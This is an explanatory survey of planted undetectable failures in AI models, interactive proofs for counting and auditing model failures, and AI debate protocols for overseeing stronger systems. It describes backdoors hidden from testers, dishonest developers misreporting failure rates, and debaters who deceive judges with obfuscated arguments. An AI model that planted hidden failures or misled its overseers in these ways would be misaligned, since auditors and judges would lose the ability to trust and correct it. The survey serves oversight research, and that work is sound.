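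Each of the two strings is completely random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x doesn't reach the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, one pair of questions gives the wrong label at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority over 11 independent pairs reduces the chance of a wrong label to below three in a hundred million for every x, even one the trainer designed to fail. The paper extends the idea to answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and to some dominated by a few periodic patterns.

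Nobody has such a formula for photographs of stop signs. Randomized smoothing provides a more limited form of the same protection for images, because its certificate holds even if a dishonest trainer planted a failure within the certified radius.

### Which hardness assumptions still stand

Researchers haven't proved that any function is one-way, as Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains, and without one-way functions secure cryptography is impossible. The hidden failures above therefore depend on assumptions that a new algorithm could overturn. In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned several other long-standing assumptions about computation, but not these.

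| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some pigeonhole problems are hard | One-way permutations or collision-resistant hash functions exist | Stands |
| Garg and colleagues: signed inputs | One-way functions exist and are hard enough to allow short signatures | Stands |
| Planted failures hidden from testers who only run the model | Some signature scheme is secure | Stands, though some cryptography in use has new weaknesses |
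| Planted failures in random Fourier features | Problems about lattices without special structure are hard | Stands |
| Planted failures in random ReLU networks | Sparse PCA is hard | Stands |
| Bubeck and colleagues: robust classifiers that are hard to learn | None, but the result covers only statistical queries | Unaffected |

The best-known hypothesis to be disproved was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed ε above zero, any algorithm needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that need only 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. As n grows, the new exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues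 (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that this result is consistent with an older conjecture, from 1990, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a power of n below 1. Algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026).

The new algorithms don't threaten most cryptography, which assumes only that no polynomial-time attack exists. Only Garg and colleagues' short signatures need a closer look, because the team suggests building them from exponentially hard one-way functions. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the speed-up from 3-SAT to every problem that a computer could solve in t steps if it always guessed right. Reversing a function is such a problem,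 since the computer can guess the input and check it. If computing the function on an n-bit input takes about n steps, reversing it now takes less than exponential time, so the function can't be exponentially hard to reverse. But if computing it takes n log n steps, Strassle's bound is worse than trying all 2^n inputs, and the function may still be exponentially hard to reverse.

The signatures don't need to be that hard to break. Suppose breaking a k-bit key takes only 2^√k steps. For inputs of n bits, choosing k = (log₂ n)^4 makes an attack take n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. The signatures are still far shorter than the inputs once n is large.

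The lattice assumption was tested more directly on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind used in the main post-quantum encryption and signature standards. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the algorithm would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, and therefore more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who worked on both the planted failures and their removal, told NPR that the attack is "very, very theoretical".

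The planted failures rely on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported that its other three papers increased its confidence in these lattices, in an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. More than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the work also took it as meaningful evidence that the mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices are secure. This is bad news for an auditor, because the same evidence suggests that the planted failures are undetectable.

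OpenAI and Anthropic announced jointly in December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies haven't named the affected schemes or published their methods. Mowshowitz reports that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, an elliptic curve that websites use for signatures and for agreeing on keys. A planted failure that used a weakened signature scheme might become detectable, but the trainer could switch to another scheme, since the theorem requires only that some secure scheme exists.

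Individual schemes can be broken without affecting that requirement. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Still, confidence in the remaining assumptions should be lower than it was a year ago. As *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts, researchers announced within a few weeks that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), its stronger version and a long-standing conjecture about finding three numbers that sum to zero were all false. Many results had depended on each. A failure that is infeasible to find today may therefore become findable without any change to the model.

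## Proving to a weak judge that many failures exist

A critic who can find failures may want to convince a judge that a model has many of them, which one witness isn't enough to show. The judge may also distrust the critic, and may be able to run the model only a few hundred times. Complexity theorists study this situation as an *interactive proof*, in which a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* it has no reason to trust. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random. In a good protocol, a prover with a true claim can convince the verifier with high probability (*completeness*), and a prover with a false claim fails with high probability, whatever it answers (*soundness*).

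### The set lower bound protocol

In 1986, Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser published a *set lower bound protocol*, an exchange in which a prover convinces a verifier that a set has at least a stated size. They used it to show that interactive proofs lose no power when the verifier's coin tosses are public, as Holenstein and Künzler (2018) recount in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*.

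Suppose a model's inputs are strings of n bits. The prover claims that the failure set F has at least K members, and the verifier should reject the claim if F has at most K/2. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the protocol in this form:

1. The verifier chooses a hash length k so that 2^k is between two and four times K.
2. It picks a random function h from n-bit inputs to k-bit strings and a random k-bit target y, and sends both to the prover.
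3. The prover looks for a failing input x with h(x) = y and sends it back.
4. The verifier computes h(x) and runs the model on x. It accepts the round if the hash matches the target and the model fails.

These hash functions only have to be *pairwise independent*, which means that for any two different inputs, every pair of hash values is equally likely. Unlike SHA-256, they don't have to be hard to reverse. For 60-bit inputs, the verifier can treat each input x as an element of a finite field, a number system with 2^60 elements in which division works. It picks a and b from the field at random, computes ax + b and keeps the first k bits. For any two different inputs, exactly one choice of a and b gives any particular pair of values of ax + b, so all pairs of hash values are equally likely.

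The members of F hash to at most |F| different values, so a random target matches one of them with probability at most |F|/2^k. If F has at most K/2 members, even a dishonest prover succeeds in a round with probability at most K/2^(k+1).

Suppose that F has at least K members, and consider any K of them. Each one hits the target with probability 2^-k, so their probabilities add up to p = K/2^k. This sum counts a round more than once if several members hit the target. Subtracting the probability that both members of each pair hit it removes at least the excess. There are K(K−1)/2 pairs, and by pairwise independence both members of a given pair hit the target with probability 2^(-2k), so the total subtracted is less than p²/2. An honest prover therefore succeeds with probability at least p − p²/2.

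For example, suppose the inputs have 60 bits and the judge must distinguish the prover's claim of 2^40 failures from the alternative of at most 2^39. With a 41-bit hash, p is 1/2. An honest prover succeeds in a round with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, and a dishonest prover succeeds with probability at most 2^39/2^41 = 1/4.

One round can't distinguish a success probability of 3/8 from one of 1/4, so the verifier repeats the exchange with new hashes and targets. It accepts the claim if the prover succeeds in at least 5/16 of the rounds, the midpoint between the two probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, 590 rounds keep the chance of either kind of error below 1%. A more exact calculation roughly halves the number of rounds needed. A dishonest prover gains nothing by planning across rounds, because whether a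 suitable input exists depends only on that round's hash and target.

Random testing takes far more work than the protocol, in which the verifier runs the model at most 590 times. If there are 2^40 failures, about one input in a million fails, so the verifier would need 4.8 million random tests for a 99% chance of seeing one. It would need more than 60 million to tell 2^40 failures from 2^39 as reliably as the protocol does.

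The protocol can also separate competing claims that differ by less than a factor of two. If the sizes differ by only 1%, the two parties can run it on lists of 70 failing inputs instead of single ones. There are |F|^70 such lists, so the 1% difference grows to a factor of 1.01^70, which is about 2.

### Turning size into probability

The size of F gives equal weight to every string of bits, including meaningless strings that no user would send. If a program G generates each input from a uniformly random R-bit seed, the parties can hash the seeds instead of the inputs. The failure rate is the number of seeds that lead to a failure, divided by 2^R. The prover returns a seed r with h(r) = y, and the verifier runs G on r and then runs the model on the resulting input. Each input is weighted by the number of seeds that produce it, so inputs that G generates often count for more.

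Suppose each input is generated from a 256-bit seed, and the prover claims that at least 1 in 2^20 of these inputs (about one in a million) fail. The prover has to show that at least 2^236 seeds lead to failures. With a 237-bit hash, the two acceptance probabilities are again 3/8 and 1/4, so 590 rounds are still enough.

This works only for inputs that come from a program, because conversations with real users have no seeds to hash. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, also let the parties choose a generator's seeds, but they point out that people rarely evaluate a model to learn how it does on synthetic data.

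### What the prover has to know

To pass the 60-bit test, a prover must produce failing inputs in at least 185 of the 590 rounds, which leaves the verifier with well over a hundred checked witnesses. So where a verifier can check failures directly, the protocol doesn't remove the need for a witness, and someone who has only an isoperimetric theorem can't answer even one round. The protocol does add evidence that the set of failures is large. A prover who listed 185 failures might have taken them all from one tiny part of the input space, but members of a small set rarely hit the protocol's random targets.

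Blind search is enough for a prover in this example. Unless a is 0, exactly 2^19 inputs, about half a million, have the target hash, and a company could run a small model on all of them. But the number of candidates grows as failures get rarer. At a failure rate of one in 2^100, there would be about 2^99 candidates per round, and blind search would be as impractical for the prover as for a tester. A gradient attack that produced a different failing input every time wouldn't necessarily help, because in the 60-bit example it would need about 2^41 outputs to find one with the target hash.

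A prover that understands the failures can do much better. Suppose the model fails on every input that starts with a certain 20 bits, which gives 2^40 failures. The hash ax + b is linear in the bits of x, so the prover only has to solve 41 linear equations for the remaining 40 bits. But a prover that can describe the failures this simply doesn't need the protocol. It can name the 20 bits, and the verifier can test 300 random inputs that start with them. If all 300 fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of such inputs do.

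The protocol is therefore most useful when failures are too rare for the verifier to sample and too scattered to describe, but the prover can still find one that hashes to a given value. A regulator who can run the model only a few hundred times might use the protocol to check the work of a critic with a large computer.

### Counting failures with a solver

For small networks, a logic solver can do the prover's part of the protocol. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. They translated each network and a failure criterion into a logical formula and counted its solutions with a program called ApproxMC. The program adds random equations on the input bits, which work like the hash and target, until few enough solutions remain for a solver to list. It then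 doubles the number of remaining solutions once for each equation added. At the team's usual settings, the result is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%.

Their 84 networks had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The tool solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each, including some with 2^96 possible inputs. For one set of problems, the team shrank images of handwritten digits to 10 by 10 black or white pixels and counted the altered images that the network misclassified. The largest network correctly classified 88% of unaltered test images. It misclassified 13% of the images that differed from a test image by at most two pixels and 39% of those that differed by exactly five.

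Baluta and colleagues conclude that this network, the most accurate of four, also had the most adversarial inputs. Their counts support this only for five-pixel changes, where the tool timed out on 17 of the 30 images. That comparison didn't need a solver, because only about 75 million images differ from a given one in exactly five pixels, and a computer can test them all.

The team also trained networks to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern of pixels appears. One network gave that answer for 77.7% of test images with the pattern, but for only 0.19% of all possible images with it. People who use the network would care about the first figure. Random sampling would also have been enough here, since about 5,000 tests can estimate the 0.19% rate to within a factor of 1.8. Solvers have an advantage only when failures are much rarer.

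*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) describes a faster counter that handles these networks directly and produces a certificate for each count. A separate program can check the certificate, so a judge doesn't have to trust the counter.

Most networks aren't binarized, and *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for counting failures in these. The method uses an existing verification program to check whether a region of inputs contains any failures and whether it contains any successes. If it contains both, the method splits the region in half and checks each half the same way. On a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, it counted 8,951 failures among the 10,201 possible input pairs. The method soon becomes too slow for larger networks, and probably no exact method can avoid this,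 because the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Their faster method keeps one half at random after each split and doubles the final count to compensate. The result is right on average, but a single run can be far off. To get a reliable lower bound, the method divides each run's result by a safety factor and keeps the lowest. With a factor of 2, each divided result is too high at most half the time, so the lowest of ten is too high less than once in a thousand times. The team tested the method on ACAS Xu, a neural-network system for avoiding aircraft collisions. The method decides where to split by sampling failures, so it too depends on finding witnesses.

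### Proving that failures are few

A developer usually wants to prove instead that a model has few failures. The set lower bound protocol can't show this, because a dishonest developer could withhold failing inputs. Probably no protocol for this claim works for every model in a fixed number of rounds.

A network can represent any logical formula by failing exactly on the inputs that make the formula true. Suppose we add a bit that the network ignores, so that every failure appears twice, and then add a single input that always fails. The failure set now has one member if the formula is never true, and at least three if it is sometimes true. A general method for proving that a failure set has one member rather than two or more would therefore also prove that a formula is never true.

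Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that if constant-round proofs of that kind existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a ladder of problem types that alternate "there is" with "for all". *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2018) lists several results about cryptography that rest on the same consequence. Complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

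The verifier can do better if it holds a failing input s, drawn at random from the failure set, that the prover doesn't know. In Fortnow's protocol, from *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, the verifier picks a random hash function with b output bits and sends the prover the function and the hash of s. The prover then has to name s. A powerful prover can find s if the failure set is small, because s is probably the only member with that hash. In a large set, many members share the hash, so the prover has to guess.

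With a 20-bit hash, for example, an honest prover names s at least 90% of the time if there are at most about 105,000 failures. No prover can name s more than 10% of the time if there are over 84 million. The protocol gives little information about sizes in between, so it is much coarser than the lower bound.

A verifier can find a suitable secret s by testing random inputs until one fails, but the number of tests it took already indicates the failure rate. The protocol would be more useful if s came from somewhere else, such as a user's complaint the developer hadn't seen. But s would still have to be a random draw from all the failures, and the failures users complain about are probably not typical.

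### Exact counts by sum-check

The sum-check protocol avoids the barrier to constant-round proofs by using one round for each bit of the input. It proves the exact number of failures, even if that number is zero, but the model and the failure criterion must be written as a polynomial.

Suppose a model takes three bits and fails when the first is 1 and at least one of the others is 1, so it fails on 110, 101 and 111. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x turns the failure criterion into the polynomial g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃), which is 1 for a failing input and 0 for any other. Adding up g over all eight inputs gives the number of failures, 3. The prover and judge do all their arithmetic modulo a prime, here 101. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4.

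1. The verifier asks for the total as a polynomial in x₁, with x₂ and x₃ summed over 0 and 1. The true answer is 3x₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it has to lie, and sends 4x₁, say.
2. The verifier picks a random number, such as 10, and puts it in place of x₁. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, x₂, x₃) adds up to 40, when it really adds up to 30.
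3. They repeat these steps for x₂ and then x₃, until every variable has a random value.
4. The verifier computes g at that point itself and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

The verifier misses the lie only if it picks a random number at which the false and true polynomials agree. The polynomials 4x₁ and 3x₁ agree only at 0, which the verifier picks with probability 1/101. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With n variables and a prime q, the verifier therefore misses a false claim with probability at most nd/q. For 60 variables, a degree of 1,000 and a prime above 2^60, this bound is about five in a hundred trillion.

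An honest prover has to add up g over every possible input, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The polynomials are also large. Baluta and colleagues' formulas, for networks of at most 51,410 parameters, had up to 3.5 million variables, and sum-check needs one round for each variable. The importance of sum-check here is mainly theoretical. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on the same idea to prove that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

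### When a person decides what counts as a failure

In its last step, the sum-check verifier evaluates the failure criterion at a point such as (10, 7, 25). These numbers aren't bits, so the point isn't an input to the model. A computer can still evaluate the criterion there if it is written as a polynomial. But if a person decides what counts as a failure, the verifier would have to ask them a meaningless question about a picture whose pixels are 10, 7 and 25 in arithmetic modulo 101.

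Complexity theorists model such a person as an *oracle*, a source of answers that others can query but not inspect. A proof method *relativizes* if it still works when the prover and the verifier can both query the same oracle. The table shows whether each method relativizes.

| Method | Claim it supports | What the verifier asks the human judge | Still works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A failure rate | Whether each tested input fails | Yes |
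| Set lower bound | At least K failures | Whether each input the prover returns fails | Yes |
| Fortnow's upper bound | Few failures | Nothing, once it has a secret failing input | Yes |
| Sum-check | An exact number of failures | The value of the criterion at points that aren't inputs | No |

Shamir's theorem fails, along with the sum-check protocol, when both parties can consult an oracle that gives random answers. Some problems in PSPACE then no longer have a single-prover proof. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that an interactive proof must relativize, meaning that it still works when both parties can consult any oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. That seems right for failures involving stop signs or harmful advice, which only people can judge. It is too strict for failures with a formal definition, such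 as a program that returns an unsorted list. Two provers who argue against each other restore the power that a single prover loses, which is one reason for the interest in AI debate.

Chen and colleagues look for methods that need only one prover, because debate assumes that the two debaters are equally able and that one is honest. No single-prover method can work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle. For example, if the result depends on whether the number of the oracle's "yes" answers is odd, one false answer reverses it, so the verifier would have to check every answer.

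They therefore consider computations whose result doesn't change if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover carries out the computation, and the verifier checks a random sample of the answers. If ε is 1%, the prover has to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and a verifier who checks 460 answers at random would catch at least one false answer 99% of the time.

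The method is harder to apply when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier must also check that the prover asked the right questions. The prover first sends a checksum of each batch of questions and answers, which stops it from changing them later. The verifier then works back from the last batch to the first. It needs a number of oracle queries roughly proportional to the number of batches divided by ε. If the prover can't break certain cryptography, on the order of 1/ε queries are enough.

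This approach suits claims about rates better than claims of existence. Suppose people judge 100,000 outputs, and a critic claims that more than 5% are failures. If the true figure is 10%, changing 1% of the judgements doesn't affect the conclusion, so spot checks are enough. The claim that at least one output is a failure may depend on a single judgement, but then the critic can show that output. A single judgement could also overturn a developer's claim that none of the outputs is a failure, and the developer has no single output that would prove it.

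Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs only one oracle query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A computer can put any database into that form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement.

### Checking a claimed rate

Couteau and colleagues use spot checks to let an auditor verify the failure rate a developer reports. In the simplest version, the two parties agree on 40,000 random inputs, and the developer reports whether the model fails on each one. The auditor computes the average, then checks only 460 of the reports by evaluating the corresponding outputs. The auditor picks these at random after the developer has sent all the reports. To shift the average by one percentage point, the developer would have to misreport at least 400 results, and the checks would expose this 99% of the time.

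In general, let g be the gap between the largest error in a claimed rate that the auditor must tolerate and the smallest it must reject. The developer needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues proved that nobody can do better. If the inputs are real data, the auditor must collect about 1/g² of them, though it evaluates only a few. If a generator produces the inputs from chosen seeds, the auditor needs only about 1/g of them.

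This method can support a claim that failures are rare, but only to within g. This is consistent with the barrier to proving that failures are few, because that barrier concerns differences as small as one failing input in the whole space. Random sampling can already distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

The developer and the auditor may also disagree about which outputs are failures. Each scores outputs from 0 to 1, and Couteau and colleagues allow the two scores to differ by any amount on a share ρ of inputs and by up to γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ, and their protocol works if g is more than 2κ. If the two sides give opposite verdicts on 2% of outputs and agree on the others, g must be above four percentage points. A developer could not use the protocol to prove that fewer than one output in a thousand is harmful unless the two sides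 agreed almost perfectly.

### Claims about a whole distribution

Other claims are about a distribution, such as how evenly a set of test questions covers the possible topics. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began the study of interactive proofs for such claims in 2018, and Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum extended it to every property that doesn't depend on the names of the items. The verifier sees only random samples, while the prover knows the whole distribution. If there are k possible items, about √k samples are enough for a range of tasks with the prover's help. A protocol by Herman in which all the verifier's coin tosses are public uses about k^(2/3) samples, according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026).

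*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) compares these numbers with what a verifier needs without a prover. It takes the verifier about k/log k samples to distinguish distributions over k items that are close to uniform from those that are far from it. Ignoring constant factors, that is tens of billions of samples for a trillion items, compared with roughly a million with a prover.

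Chiesa and Gur showed that a verifier needs on the order of √k samples to check a proof that a distribution is uniform. The verifier knows exactly what an honest prover would say about a uniform distribution, so it could generate the prover's messages itself. Any proof that needed fewer samples could therefore be turned into a uniformity test that uses equally few samples and no prover, and no such test exists.

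Canonne and colleagues found that verifying the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, takes only a constant number of samples, however many items there are. In a simple game that shows how, the verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the distribution or an item chosen uniformly at random, and the prover has to say which it was. How often the prover can be right depends on the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of items. A prover who knows both distributions can answer correctly 95% of the time if the distance is 0.9, but no prover can be right more than 55% of the time if it is 0.1. Twenty rounds distinguish the two cases with about 98% confidence.

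The same game works for any two distributions that the verifier can sample. A critic could use it to show that a developer's test questions don't resemble the questions users ask, by repeatedly and correctly identifying which set a question came from. The critic wouldn't have to explain the difference or show a failure, but the judge would have good reason to doubt that the failure rate measured in testing applies to real use.

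## Debates in which a flaw is known to exist but cannot be located

AI debate relies on the honest debater to identify the faulty part of an opponent's argument. The method fails if the honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can't tell which part is faulty.

### Errors that neither debater could find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate by having people argue about physics problems. They changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of words. They found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they studied, and the judge couldn't distinguish it from an honest argument.

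In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After 13 rounds there are 8,192 statements, only one of them false, and the opponent has no idea which.

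Checking a few steps at random is unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps gives a 1% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance requires checking 9,000. Random checks work much better on an argument that can fail only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 10,000 steps must be wrong, checking 100 will find a wrong one at least 63% of the time.

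A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step. Experts often trust an answer because they have solved many similar problems, and they can't easily turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check.

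Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is composite without finding a factor, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

As printed, the example doesn't quite work, because comparing X with the square root of RSA-2048 identifies a false claim. One of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. The example works if the dishonest debater considers only factors up to the square root and chooses X so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater then knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which. A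 debater who could always tell would find the smaller prime after about 1,000 such splits, but no published method can factor a number of this size in a practical time.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, which claims that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right about composite numbers. The dishonest debater can say that one of these claims is false without saying which, professing not to know. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool anyone, because the honest debater could point out that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments.

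They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). A yes-or-no problem is in MA if a checker that makes some random choices can test a written proof of "yes". If the answer is yes, the checker accepts some proof with probability above 2/3, and if the answer is no, it accepts every proof with probability below 1/3. The length of the proof and the checker's running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

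Debate's inventors had hoped for much more than this. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) covered all of PSPACE, including claims whose full argument is exponentially long, because the debaters would unpack only one path through the argument. But the result assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could always find the faulty branch.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept the restriction to arguments that a debater can write out. In their simplest protocol, the first debater writes down every step. The second checks the steps by predicting what a person would say, then names one that is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so for an argument of 10,000 steps, the second debater makes up to 10,000 checks and the judge makes one.

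People often disagree about a step, such as whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear methodological flaw, so in a second version the first debater states what share of people would say yes. If the other debater objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the stated share. This works well only if small errors in those shares barely affect the conclusion, which is true of an average over many answers but not of a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd.

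An obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 fails under these rules, because nobody could write out a separate step for every possible factor. But an honest debater loses too if the only argument people can follow is too long to write. The protocol also relies on the models to predict human judgement accurately at every step.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, lets the honest side win without finding the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, in which Alice, the prover, defends an answer and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

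1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice starts with a small reward that depends on how much probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
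4. An agreed rule works out how likely the main claim is if Bob's new probabilities are right. If the result differs from his earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference on average and he loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they return to step 2. At the last level the judge decides whether the subclaim is true, and they settle the bet against that verdict.

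Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities imply that the main claim is false, as he said at the start, so Alice gains nothing in that round. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it next, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

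An honest Alice faces a different problem, because Bob may spread a large error thinly over many subclaims. Suppose she answers that a drug works because two thirds of the studies support it, and Bob gives this true conclusion only a 20% chance. To reverse the majority, he must cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting studies at once. To stay consistent with his 20%, he must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points about some study. If her conclusion instead needed 100 subclaims all to be true, he could be wrong by less than one point on each.

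The protocol therefore needs a *stability* condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For the drug studies ρ is 4, and for the 100 subclaims it is 100. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round to compensate for Bob's error shrinking as Alice traces it through the subclaims.

If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable. So an unstable argument for a true claim may lose, but Alice can't gain on average by using one for a false claim.

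The 2025 version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

Bob's guarantee also has two limitations. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's. They also prove only that a winning strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it in the proof needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it on a hard question. The theorem frees Bob from having to produce a witness, but developers would still have to hope that training finds his strategy.

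### Objections from other researchers

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a forum post that introduced the protocol. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She pointed out that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting the honest ones. The protocol still effectively excludes arguments that need every step to be right, including most mathematical proofs. The corrected definition allows them, but ρ is then as large as the number of subclaims, so the protocol does no better than searching at random.

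Barnes thought that obfuscation might be rare in practice. The honest debaters in her experiments may have argued badly, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but they leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. She could then plant a false subclaim, wait for Bob to call it probable and collect the reward for saying that his estimate was too high. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, as when they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds. Relying on the guarantee would also be unsafe where one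 party has planted a failure in a model and kept the key.

Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could choose ones on which the judge will be wrong. Irving agreed that a consistent bias could make debate unsafe, but thought researchers might find protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error. In a separate 2025 post, the UK's AI Security Institute proposes a partial remedy for a judge who is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, when no one knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, which he chooses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins exactly when some argument for her answer can withstand that many errors.

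But this depends on how people count the questions. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people almost never face and usually get wrong. A judge who is wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions could then be wrong on most of the questions that decide debates.

### Sampling the fragile parts

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that covers the same stable problems with simpler rules. Alice gives subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and they repeat the process with that one.

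If Alice's main claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. After d rounds, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates are enough to catch her at least once with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements.

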